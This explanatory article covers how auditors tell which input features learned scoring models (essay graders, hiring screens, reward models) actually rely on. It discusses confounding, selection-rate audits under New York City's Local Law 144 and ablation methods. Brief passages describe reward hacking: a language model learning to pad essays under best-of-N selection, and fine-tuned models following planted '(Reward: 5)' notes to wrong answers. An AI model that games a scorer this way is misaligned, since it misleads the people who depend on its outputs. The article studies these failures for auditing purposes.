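# Detecting which features a learned scoring model really relies on

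## What a learned scoring model is and what relying on a feature means

A learned scoring model takes an input, such as an essay, a résumé or a chatbot answer, and returns a score or a preference. A training algorithm sets its scoring rule instead of a programmer. Developers usually collect judgements people have already made, and the algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs resemble those judgements. Schools and testing companies use such models to grade, employers use them to sort applicants, and AI developers use them to train chatbots.

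Nobody wrote the model's scoring rule, so nobody can look it up. A model can give sensible scores for bad reasons. For instance, it may score good essays highly because it rewards length and good essays tend to be long. Auditing methods help find out which properties of an input a score depends on. Auditors use different methods for different questions, and audits often go wrong when someone mistakes the answer to one question for the answer to another.

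### Graders, hiring screens and reward models

Graders are the oldest of these systems. They take a student's text and return a mark, usually on the scale that human examiners use. Early essay scorers fed simple measurements, such as length and variety of vocabulary, into a regression formula; neural networks later learned their own measurements from the text. Many recent graders combine the two approaches. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) describe one that their employer, a testing company, built for a test of personal and professional skills. Students explain how they would handle a situation such as a quarrel between the two leaders of a group project. A large language model (LLM) picks out relevant features of each answer, and a regression turns them into a score. The developers trained and tested the system on 26,571 answers that human raters had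 marked from 1 to 5.

An LLM judge, which skips that training step, is a general language model that a user prompts to score or compare texts. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) told several models that they were expert essay graders and asked for a mark from 1 to 6, in some runs with the full rubric attached. The models had no special training on marked essays, so whatever standards they applied came from their general training. The human marks were used only afterwards, to evaluate the models' marks.

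Hiring screens rate or rank job applicants. The vendor HireVue scores recorded interviews. According to its *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025), software transcribes the candidate's speech, a language model converts the transcript into 768 numbers, and a regression converts those numbers into a score for a competency such as adaptability. The company trained its models to mimic expert raters and draws on 99,411 of their ratings.

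For résumé screens, the choice of training label is less obvious. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) lists three options. A model can predict whether a recruiter would grant an interview. It can predict whether the firm would hire the applicant after an interview, learning only from people who had one. Or it can predict hiring while counting everyone who never got an interview as a failure. Li and her co-authors chose the second option because the other two confuse the recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision. More recently, LLM judges have entered hiring too. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tests four open-weight language models that receive a résumé and a job description.

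A reward model scores the outputs of a language model, and developers use its scores to train that language model or to select among its answers. A prompt and an answer go in, and a single number comes out. The training data consist of comparisons. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained a family of reward models on 26 million pairs of answers, each with a winner and a loser. People verified a small part of the data, and automated filtering by language models and reward models handled the rest. Most reward models learn from such pairs through the Bradley–Terry formula:

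P(A beats B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, r is the model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts r to make the recorded winners more probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this is a logistic regression on score differences. Because only the differences matter, adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change any predicted preference, and a score of 7 can't be interpreted without the score of another answer to the same prompt.

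The labels also carry little information. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that each label records which answer won but not which qualities decided the choice. If the winners tend to be both more accurate and longer, accuracy and length each explain much of the data, and the model has to learn some mixture of the two from patterns across many pairs.

### Why agreement with human raters is not enough

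Developers normally defend a scoring model by showing that its scores agree with people's. In essay scoring, the usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the disagreements between two raters with those expected by chance and counts large disagreements much more heavily than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For ASAP 2.0, a collection of essays by American school students, *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.745 between human raters. The best LLM judge that Kucia and colleagues tried on the same collection reached 0.60.

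HireVue uses plain correlation and reports an average of 0.69 in its explainability statement. Its help page, *The science behind AI scored*, gives 0.77 and defines reliability as how closely a model replicates trained human raters. For reward models, the equivalent is the share of answer pairs in which the model scores the labeled winner higher.

These numbers matter because a grader is useless if competent examiners constantly disagree with it. But the numbers only compare outputs, and very different rules can produce nearly the same outputs on the same inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) makes the general point that one training procedure can yield many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave quite differently in deployment. Arbitrary details of the training run may determine which of these models the developers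 get. In a typical pile of essays, the good ones are longer, better spelled and better argued, so a rule based on any one of those properties will rank the pile in roughly the right order.

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, examined three neural essay scorers with kappas between 0.74 and 0.78 and concluded that they behaved as if each essay were a bag of words, with a few words determining the score regardless of context. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports French essay scorers that beat human raters on every agreement measure. On essays that divided the human raters, however, the models still tracked linguistic features, while the humans seemed to use other information as well. This finding is correlational, so it only suggests what the models use.

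A model can agree closely with human raters because it has copied their biases. If the raters favour long essays, a model that does the same will agree with them more than one that does not. Li and her co-authors cite an audit of a résumé screen in which the two most favoured variables were the name Jared and having played high school lacrosse. They suggest that a model might favour lacrosse players because social class or "cultural fit" has historically predicted success in the hiring process. In that case, the screen has correctly learned labels that are biased.

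### Reliance and shortcuts

A feature is any describable property of the input, such as its length, its spelling, its factual accuracy, or a name it contains. A scoring model *relies* on a feature if changing that feature alone changes the model's score. Changing one feature alone is hard in practice. Adding a paragraph makes an essay longer, but it also adds content, so a higher score afterwards does not show reliance on length. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) expresses this idea as an average treatment effect, the mean change in score when one attribute changes and everything else stays fixed. Reliance comes in degrees and can differ from input to input. For example, a single spelling mistake might have no effect on a grader's score even though twenty would lower it.

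*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "reliance" differently. It defines "linear reliance" as the weights in the best linear approximation of the reward on a given audit distribution, meaning the collection of inputs used in the audit. Those weights can change when the collection changes, even though the model stays the same. They describe how features and scores vary together, not what happens to the score when someone edits a feature.

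A *shortcut* is a feature that the model relies on but that the score is not meant to measure. The best-known older definition, from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), is a decision rule that works on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. The two definitions usually cover the same cases, but for scoring models it seems better to define shortcuts by the purpose of the score, because a shortcut that the human raters also use may never fail on any benchmark they marked.

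So nobody can identify a shortcut by inspecting the model alone, because someone has to decide what the score is for. Essay collections for learners of English often include a separate mark for grammar or writing conventions, and a grader that ignored spelling there would be defective. Walsh and Ivan's test measures collaboration and critical thinking, and its designers count spelling, grammar and organisation as irrelevant, so sensitivity to spelling would be a shortcut. A hiring screen for proofreaders and one for welders should presumably differ in the same way. Length is harder to classify because it is partly a sign of quality and partly padding, since a longer answer may contain a step that a shorter one leaves out. Lamparth and colleagues concede that their division into spurious and relevant features cannot separate the two parts.

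### Four questions and a scorer that counts words

An auditor who asks whether a model "uses" a feature may have any of these questions in mind:

- Association: does the feature go along with the score in some collection of inputs?
- Encoding: do the model's internal activations carry the feature?
- Reliance: does changing the feature alone change the score?
- Exploitation: will the feature shift when someone optimises outputs for the score?

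An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose an essay scorer outputs only the number of words. In one collection of essays, length correlates at 0.7 with quality as judged by a panel of careful readers, so the score does too. HireVue reports about the same figure for its interview models, though this is no evidence that those models count words.

If we improve the essay without changing its length, by repairing the argument and replacing a false claim with a true one of the same number of words, the score does not change. The model does not rely on quality, even though quality correlates with the score.

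Retraining can mislead in the opposite direction. The developers might delete word count from the inputs and train a new scorer on the number of sentences, paragraphs and distinct words. Those quantities track length closely, so the new scorer may also reach 0.7, which makes length look dispensable even though the original scorer still depends on nothing else. The result shows only that the training procedure can find a substitute for word count. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) uses "model reliance" for how much a given model depends on a variable and "algorithm reliance" for what happens after refitting without it.

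Finding a feature inside the network doesn't show that the scorer relies on it. For example, a scorer might have a hidden layer with two units, one for length and one for quality, and output 1 × length + 0 × quality. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a feature from internal activations, would easily find quality there, but quality has no effect on the score because its weight is zero. Real scorers could easily be similar, because developers often build them on pre-trained language models that encode far more than any one scoring task needs.

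Someone may also optimise for the score, for example through best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N outputs from a language model. With 100 essays, this scorer picks the longest. If lengths follow a normal distribution, that essay will be about 2.5 standard deviations longer than average. Its expected quality will be about 1.75 standard deviations above average, provided the link between length and quality is linear and holds in that batch. Selection by a bad rule can therefore still help for a while, but it stops helping once the language model learns to pad, because padding raises the score without improving the essay.

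| Question | Length | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Yes, perfectly | Yes, at 0.7 |
| Encoding | Yes | Yes, in the version with a hidden layer |
| Reliance | Yes | No |
| Exploitation | Yes | Only while longer essays are also better |

If a scorer rewards length and penalises repetition, its scores may show no association with length in a collection where the long essays are also the repetitive ones. A model may also rely on a feature that optimisation does not change because the writer has no control over it. A feature with a tiny effect on the scores of ordinary essays can have a large effect once optimised outputs contain far more of it than any text in the audit.

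### Two kinds of audit error and how to measure them

An audit gives *false reassurance* when it reports no reliance on a shortcut that the model does rely on, and raises a *false alarm* when it reports reliance on a feature that the model does not use. Both can happen with the word-counting scorer. An auditor who retrains without length and concludes that length does not matter has been falsely reassured. One who finds quality with a probe and concludes that the score depends on quality has raised a false alarm that makes the scorer look better than it is. A false alarm can also make a model look worse. Reber and colleagues explain that a simple comparison of average rewards can show a large effect of negative sentiment on a reward model that does not use sentiment, if the negative texts in the dataset also contain more typos.

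Researchers can count either error only if they know what the model really relies on, and for an ordinary trained model they do not. If an audit of a commercial grader finds no problem, there may be none, or the method may have missed it. Researchers usually solve this by building a *planted shortcut* into a model or dataset, so that they can check an audit method against a known answer.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) describe a way to train text classifiers that are known to rely on particular tokens, and the same logic applies to scoring models. They took collections of film reviews and online comments and added 20% more examples, each containing made-up tokens that determined the label. In the simplest version, one token always meant a positive label and another a negative one. They then checked that a model trained on the mixed data was almost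 perfect on test texts whose labels depended only on the tokens (the lowest accuracy was 99.7%), and that a model trained on the original data did no better than chance on those texts (it scored 50%). Together, these results show that the first model uses the tokens. Its accuracy on the ordinary test sets fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so a standard evaluation would have given almost no sign that it relied on the tokens.

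Measuring false alarms also requires a model that does not rely on the planted signal. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class, using medical scans and dog photographs. They then added the signal to images that a model had not assigned to that class and measured how often the prediction switched to that class. Models that switched more than 85% of the time counted as relying on the signal, and models that switched less than 10% of the time for every signal counted as normal. An audit method gives false reassurance if it finds nothing in a model that relies on the signal, and a false alarm if it flags the signal in a normal model. The methods they tested made both errors.

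One weakness of planted shortcuts is that they tend to be crude. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) argues that earlier studies covered only extreme cases, and builds a dataset with milder ones. A token that always determines the label is much easier to find than a grader's slight tendency to score long essays higher, which has many exceptions in the training data. A method that misses the token is probably not worth using on a real grader, but one that finds it may still miss the effect of length.

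## Comparing scores with features in existing data

The easiest audit needs no new inputs and no access to the model's internals. An auditor takes texts that the model has already scored, measures some feature of each one, and checks whether the feature correlates with the score. A short script can count the words or spelling mistakes in thousands of essays, so this is often the first audit run on a grader. New York City law requires a version of it in hiring. The method measures association, but people often read the result as evidence of reliance. They can then conclude that the model relies on a feature it ignores, or overlook one it uses.

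### Averages, confounders and regression

For a feature that is either present or absent, the simplest measure is the difference in means:

D = (mean score of inputs with the feature) − (mean score of inputs without it)

Suppose a grader adds one point per 100 words and ignores spelling. An auditor compares essays with more than ten spelling mistakes to those with ten or fewer. The badly spelled essays are 80 words longer on average, because longer essays have more chances for mistakes. They therefore score 0.8 points higher on average (D = +0.8), and the grader seems to reward bad spelling. Length is a confounder, something that affects the score and also differs between the two groups. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) reports a similar pattern in real marks, where human scores rose slightly with the number of language errors, possibly because longer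 essays contain more of them.

Now give the grader a spelling penalty of 0.8 points for any essay with more than ten mistakes, and keep everything else the same. In the same pile, the penalty and the length bonus cancel out. D is zero, and the auditor concludes that spelling doesn't matter. So the same confounder produces a false alarm for the grader that ignores spelling and false reassurance for the grader that penalises it. If the effects simply add up, the general formula is:

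D = a + b × g

Here a is the effect of the feature itself, b is the effect of one unit of the confounder, and g is the gap in the confounder between the two groups. In the example, b × g is 0.01 × 80 = 0.8, while a is 0 without the penalty and −0.8 with it. An auditor who knows only D can't separate the two terms. Reber and colleagues measured the error in such naive estimates for reward models by rewriting one attribute at a time.

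For features that vary by degree, such as length, auditors usually report Pearson's correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It has the same confounding problem, and it also ignores how steep the line is. A grader that scored only on length, adding one point per 10,000 words, would have a correlation of 1 with length, even though length would barely change anyone's score.

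The standard remedy for confounding is regression on several features at once:

score = b₀ + b₁ × words + b₂ × mistakes + … + remainder

Each coefficient estimates how the score changes with one feature while the other measured features stay the same. In the spelling example, regression would recover the right answer for both graders: a coefficient of 0.01 for each word, and either 0 or −0.8, depending on the grader, for having more than ten mistakes. It works there because the graders follow a formula of this kind and the auditor measured both features. But the quality of an argument can't be counted the way words can. If a grader rewards good arguments, and longer essays tend to have better arguments, a regression that leaves out argument quality will attribute some of its effect to length.

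Regression weights are also unreliable when features nearly duplicate each other. Suppose word count and sentence count correlate at 0.95 with each other, and at 0.50 and 0.48 with the score. With all variables standardized, the regression gives word count a weight of 0.45 and sentence count a weight of 0.05. If the 0.50 and the 0.48 were swapped in another sample of essays, the two weights would swap too, and the auditor would name a different feature as the important one because of a difference of 0.02.

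In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) measured 108 features of Estonian trial exam essays to predict human marks. The features included paragraph length, the rarity of the vocabulary and the number of corrections made by a spelling tool. Where features for the same marking category correlated above 0.8, they kept only the one most closely related to the mark. This is sensible for prediction, but in an audit a dropped feature might be the one the grader uses. They also found that other combinations of features and regression methods did about as well as the best one, with average errors only 0.01 to 0.04 points larger or smaller on a scale from 0 to 3. A regression that predicts scores well is therefore only weak evidence that the grader relies on the same features.

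In the same study, unnecessary punctuation marks correlated only very weakly with the score for punctuation, but including them in the regression improved its predictions. An auditor who looked at one correlation at a time would probably have dismissed them.

### Essay length and marks

A good essay usually needs some length, so a correlation of 0.5 between length and the model's score is not necessarily too high. Auditors often compare it with the correlation between length and human raters' scores on the same essays, and treat a higher correlation for the model as a warning sign.

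Kundu and Barbosa made this comparison for two early chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and Meta's Llama 2. They used essays from ASAP, an older collection of American school writing. On one of its tasks, human raters' marks correlated with essay length at 0.74 to 0.75. Llama's marks correlated with length at 0.66, and ChatGPT's at only 0.20.

Length seems to affect ChatGPT's marks the least of the three, but those marks also barely tracked what the raters valued, correlating with the human marks at only 0.21 to 0.23. A weak correlation with length doesn't show that a grader is discerning, because randomly assigned marks would have a correlation with length of about zero.

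Kucia and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and the later collection ASAP 2.0. The correlation with word count was 0.71 for human scores and 0.47 for scores from their best model, Llama-3.1-70B. On average, an essay 100 words longer than another got about half a mark more from the human raters and about a quarter of a mark more from the model. They conclude that the model is less sensitive to wordiness than people are and follows the rubric's content criteria more strictly.

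The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in marks that a straight line based on length explains. That share is about half for the human marks and 22% for Llama's, so Llama is not just counting words in these essays. The rest of the conclusion is harder to defend, because random error in a model's marks lowers their correlation with everything, including length.

We can estimate how much of the gap random error would explain. Imagine a model that copies the human mark and adds noise unrelated to length. Its correlation with length would be:

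r(model, length) = r(model, human) × r(human, length)

The published figures for kappa, average bias and spread imply that Llama's marks correlate with the human marks at about 0.61. If Llama's marks were a noisy copy of the human marks, they would correlate with essay length at 0.61 × 0.71, or about 0.43, close to the observed 0.47. A stricter reading of the rubric is therefore not needed to explain the drop from 0.71 to 0.47, since an inaccurate imitation of the human raters, including any preference they have for long essays, would produce nearly the same number.

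The model looks worse by this measure on the study's other two collections. Both contain essays by learners of English, marked separately for traits such as organisation and grammar.

| Collection | Human marks and length | Llama's marks and length | Expected from a noisy copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.47 | about 0.43 |
| DREsS | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.21 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.18 | 0.33 | below 0.18 |

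On DREsS, Kucia and colleagues call the model's sensitivity to length effectively identical to that of the human raters. But the model agrees with those raters only moderately, so copying them would not produce its correlation of 0.39 with length. On ELLIPSE, even a perfect copy would reach only 0.18. In both collections, length or something that correlates with it affects the model's marks more than the human ones. That other factor could be richer content, for which the human raters gave little credit when marking grammar or vocabulary. The correlations can't distinguish these explanations.

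A scoring model can also be defective if its scores correlate less with a feature than human scores do. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) tested six GPT and Llama models, including GPT-5 mini and Llama 4. Compared with human raters, the models tended to overrate short or underdeveloped essays and to mark down well-developed essays for minor language errors. If the short essays really were worse, the raters were right to give longer essays higher scores.

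Even the models' apparent leniency towards short essays has a simpler explanation. Mathew and colleagues also found that the models avoid very high and very low scores. A model whose scores stay near the middle will overrate essays that human raters score low, and in these collections those essays tend to be short. The model would therefore seem lenient towards short essays even if it never responded to length. Mathew and colleagues also say that existing datasets can't settle whether human raters forgive small errors when the argument is good.

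Correlation also misses differences in overall severity, because adding 100 points to every mark leaves r unchanged. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve LLM judges marked 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average. This difference may not matter for a ranking, but it matters a great deal when there is a pass mark. Adjusting the judges against a sample of human-marked essays cut the worst-case share of false fails from 56% to 10%.

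### Selection rates in hiring

Hiring screens often use a cut-off too, so auditors compare the share of each group that passes. A group's selection rate is the number selected divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 0.80 signals possible discrimination. If the feature is group membership and the score is 1 for selected and 0 for rejected, each selection rate is a mean score. The impact ratio is then like a difference in means, except that it divides the means instead of subtracting them.

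New York City's Local Law 144 has required this calculation since July 5, 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job in the city must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation. Employers must disclose impact ratios, but the law sets no minimum ratio (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*).

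Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency responsible. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's complaint handling and the accuracy of its compliance checks. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 potential cases.

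The agency has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale's alert *Don't Try This in New York City* told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the agency in general, with more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. It is not yet clear how much of this enforcement will focus on hiring tools.

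Better enforcement would produce more audits, but a published impact ratio can still mislead. Suppose a screen selects 40 of 100 applicants from group A and 36 of 100 from group B. The impact ratio is 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.90, well above four-fifths. But if group A had 40 qualified applicants, group B had 60, and the screen selected only qualified people, then it selected every qualified applicant from group A and only 60% of those from group B.

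| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 40 | 60 |
| Selected | 40 | 36 |
| Selected, as a share of all applicants | 40% | 36% |
| Selected, as a share of the qualified | 100% | 60% |

The screen accepted every qualified applicant from group A but rejected 24 of the 60 from group B, so the ratio of B's acceptance rate to A's among qualified applicants is 0.60. Qualification is a confounder. Group B was more qualified, which hides most of the difference in treatment when all applicants are compared.

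A screen can also fail the four-fifths test without using group membership. If A had 50 qualified applicants and B had 30, a screen that selected exactly the qualified ones would have an impact ratio of 0.60 and would fail. Comparing only qualified applicants fixes both cases, provided that someone can tell who is qualified. Past hiring decisions are a poor guide to that if the recruiters were biased.

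Even the corrected ratio would not show which features the screen relies on. The screen might use names, or favour a university that few people in group B attended. An auditor can test the effect of a name by submitting résumés that are identical except for the name.

These problems are relevant to a widely cited type of comparison between language models and purpose-built tools. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) compared nine LLMs with Match Score, a model sold by their employer, Eightfold, on roughly 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. Software removed names and other personal details from the résumés. A candidate counted as selected by a model if their score was at or above that model's median.

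Match Score's lowest impact ratio across racial groups was 0.957, compared with 0.809 for the best LLM, DeepSeek R1. When race and gender were combined, every LLM's lowest ratio fell below 0.80, while Match Score's was 0.906. Audits need to check more than one attribute, since GPT-4o's ratio was 0.997 for gender but 0.774 for race. Match Score was also better than the LLMs at predicting which candidates had succeeded, for instance by getting an interview or an offer.

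Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the gaps to bias inherent in the LLMs, but their data don't establish this. The models never saw the candidates' names or stated race, so any difference must have come through something else in the résumés or the jobs. The rates are not adjusted for qualification, and the authors concede that they could not account for which groups apply for which jobs. They could have compared selection rates among the candidates recorded as successful, but if recruiters saw Match Score's ratings when they chose candidates, that record would favour Match Score.

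Ratios are less certain for small groups. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.774 comes from the rate for Native American and Alaska Native candidates and has a margin of error of 0.071, so the true ratio could be above or below four-fifths.

The median cut-off also matters, because a screen can pass an audit at the median but fail at the threshold an employer actually uses. Suppose that two groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that group B's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. A cut-off that passes half of group A passes 40% of group B, so the ratio of pass rates is 0.80. If an employer interviews only the top 5% of group A, the same cut-off passes 2.9% of group B, and the ratio drops to 0.58.

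### Training on part of the input

Auditors can also use existing data to check whether a dataset makes shortcuts possible. They train a new model, called a partial-input baseline, on a part of the input that shouldn't be enough to do the task, and measure how well it does. For a reward model, an auditor might train on the answers without the user's questions. If the new model still picks the preferred answer 70% of the time, much of the data can be predicted without knowing what the user asked. Some of that may be legitimate, since a rude or garbled answer is bad whatever the question was.

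Word count is about the least information a baseline could use to predict essay marks. On ASAP 2.0 it accounts for half of the variation in human marks, so any grader trained on that collection could easily use length as a shortcut. This result doesn't show whether a particular grader does so, because the baseline is a separate model and its success is evidence only about the data.

A baseline that fails is even less informative. In a set of preference pairs, half the questions might begin with "Please", and by accident of collection, the longer answer might always win after "Please" and the shorter answer otherwise. Length doesn't help a model given only the answers, because longer answers win half the time. A model given only the question can't choose between two answers. Both do no better than chance, so the dataset looks clean, but a model given the whole input can get every pair right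 by checking whether the question begins with "Please" and comparing the answers' lengths.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) argued in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a dataset can contain trivial patterns even if a model that sees only part of each input can't detect them. They built artificial datasets with such patterns, then looked for similar ones in SNLI, a widely used collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers had treated SNLI examples as "hard" if a model that saw only the second sentence got them wrong. When such a model was also given a few trivial patterns from the first sentence, it solved 15% of those examples.

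## Removing or scrambling parts of the input

Input ablation, unlike a partial-input baseline, tests the grader or hiring screen already in use. An auditor removes or scrambles part of the input and measures how the model's scores change. The auditor only needs to be able to submit altered inputs, so outsiders can sometimes test a commercial product this way.

### Deleting, shuffling and retraining

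In the simplest version, the auditor scores an input x, deletes one part of it, and scores it again:

effect of part j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

If a model scores an essay 4.0 with its last paragraph and 3.5 without it, the paragraph's effect is 0.5. That effect can't be attributed to any single feature, because the cut essay is shorter, contains fewer ideas and has no conclusion. Some auditors mask the part instead of deleting it, replacing it with a neutral filler such as a blank token or the average value of a numerical feature. The result then depends partly on the filler.

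Shuffling measures a feature across a whole collection. Suppose a hiring screen receives a table with one row per applicant and a column for years of experience. The auditor deals out the values in that column at random, leaves the other columns alone, and compares the model's errors before and after. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, trace this method, called permutation importance, to the statistician Leo Breiman, who defined it in 2001 as:

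importance of j = Σᵢ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

Here yᵢ is the correct label for applicant i, and L is the size of the model's error.

Breiman's formula measures what a feature contributes to accuracy, so it can miss a shortcut. Suppose the screen adds a point for every applicant whose surname begins with a letter from A to M, and surnames have nothing to do with job performance. Shuffling the surnames gives the points to different people, but just as many people get one, so the average error stays about the same and the importance is roughly zero. But if half the applicants have such a surname, about half of the individual scores change by a point. Auditors looking for shortcuts should measure changes in the scores as well as in accuracy.

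An auditor can delete a feature from the training data, train a new model and compare its accuracy with the old model's. But the new model may use a substitute feature, as in the word-counting example.

| Procedure | Question it answers about the deployed model |
|---|---|
| Delete or mask | Does this input's score change when this part is missing? |
| Shuffle | Do scores in this collection depend on which input has which value? |
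| Retrain without the feature | None directly, only whether a new model could manage without it |

### When one cue can replace another

Deleting cues one at a time can miss a cue the model relies on if another cue can produce the same score. Suppose a model scores essays as max(a, b), where a is 1 if the essay has headings, b is 1 if it has linking words such as "therefore", and each is 0 otherwise. An essay with both scores 1. It still scores 1 if an auditor deletes only the headings, max(0, 1), or only the linking words, max(1, 0). From either test alone, the auditor would conclude that the deleted cue doesn't matter, but deleting both lowers the score to 0.

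Deleting cues one at a time can also overstate their combined effect. If the score is the smaller of the two cues, deleting either one lowers it by 1, and so does deleting both. Adding the separate effects would give 2, twice the true total.

Removing one cue at a time can miss a cue the model relies on if another cue can take its place. Testing cues in combination solves this in principle, but 20 cues form 190 pairs and more than a million possible subsets. Adding a cue is often easier than removing one. Suppose a model scores an essay 1 if it has headings or linking words, and 0 if it has neither. Removing the headings from an essay with both leaves the score at 1, but adding headings to an essay with neither raises it from 0 to 1, which reveals the reliance.

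*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (Jia and Wu, 2026) shows that a test that only removes parts of the input can fail badly. The paper studies models that answer multiple-choice questions, but the audit would work the same way on a scoring model that sees metadata, such as a quality label next to each essay. For the main experiment, Jia and Wu fine-tuned three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. In the training data, the note "(Reward: 5)" always appeared next to the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" next to the others.

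When Jia and Wu removed the notes, the models still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly on average, which gives little sign of a problem. But when they moved "(Reward: 5)" to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 16% for models trained on the same questions without notes. The models seem to have learned a rule like "follow the note if there is one, otherwise solve the problem", and removing the note tests only whether they can solve the problem.

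Training with the nonsense word "Florp" had the same effect, so the word "reward" wasn't essential. One model trained on reward notes also chose a wrong option marked "(Quality: High)" 80% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 17.7%. Telling models to ignore the notes barely helped.

Removing the notes did expose the models' reliance on them in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Jia and Wu turned into multiple-choice questions. Without the notes, accuracy was only 32% to 41%, compared with 81% to 87% for models trained on notes that were right half the time. So whether removal works depends on how well the model can do without the cue, and an auditor usually doesn't know that in advance. Jia and Wu suggest listing the fields a model can see, checking how well each one predicts the training label, and then both moving and removing the most predictive ones.

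The same problem affects a common test of hiring screens. An employer deletes the names from résumés, finds that the scores hardly change, and concludes that the screen doesn't use gender or ethnicity. But other details may still reveal both, such as languages, membership of a women's association or the name of a college. If one of these cues is enough for the screen, deleting the name won't change the scores. Anzenberg and colleagues removed names before scoring and still found differences in selection rates between groups, although these could also reflect differences in qualifications.

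Averages can also hide an effect. If deleting names raises one group's scores by 0.3 points and lowers an equally large group's scores by 0.3, the average change is zero, even though the names had created a 0.6-point gap between the groups. Retraining without names doesn't settle the question either, because the new screen may give more weight to the remaining cues.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

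Ablation can also make a feature look more important than it is. A résumé with the name blanked out, or an essay with every fifth word missing, may be unlike anything in the model's training data. If the score drops, the model may rely on the missing part, or it may just be reacting to an unusual input.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much accuracy a neural network can lose because altered images look unlike those it was trained on. The network correctly classified 76.68% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing a random 90% of each image's pixels with an average colour cut its accuracy to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels contained enough information for most of the classifications. Missing information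 explains only about 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost, and the rest seems to come from the unfamiliar look of the images.

Retraining makes the damaged images familiar, but it also replaces the model being audited, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Redundancy is still a problem too, since accuracy may not fall until every copy of the same information is gone. Hooker and colleagues designed the procedure to compare methods for ranking the importance of pixels. Even in that use, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in the procedure's results.

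Shuffling a feature's values avoids blanks, but it can create impossible combinations. Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch give the example of a medical model that receives both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status creates records of pregnant men, and the importance score then depends partly on how the model handles them.

One test of shuffling used artificial data with ten features, where the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the ninth had a weight of 1.2. When the features were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly. When the first two were strongly correlated (correlation parameter 0.9), shuffling made random forests and neural networks appear to depend on those two more than on the other three with the same weight, and often more than on the ninth. For linear models, shuffling still ranked the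 features correctly.

A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, shows why. Suppose the outcome depends only on x₁, but x₂ is nearly always high when x₁ is high and low when x₁ is low. The training data then contains almost no examples with one high and the other low. Shuffling x₂ creates many such points, and each tree predicts their outcomes from whichever training examples its branches group with them. Some trees use examples with a high x₁ and others use examples with a low one. The forest's prediction therefore changes with x₂, even though x₂ has no effect on the outcome.

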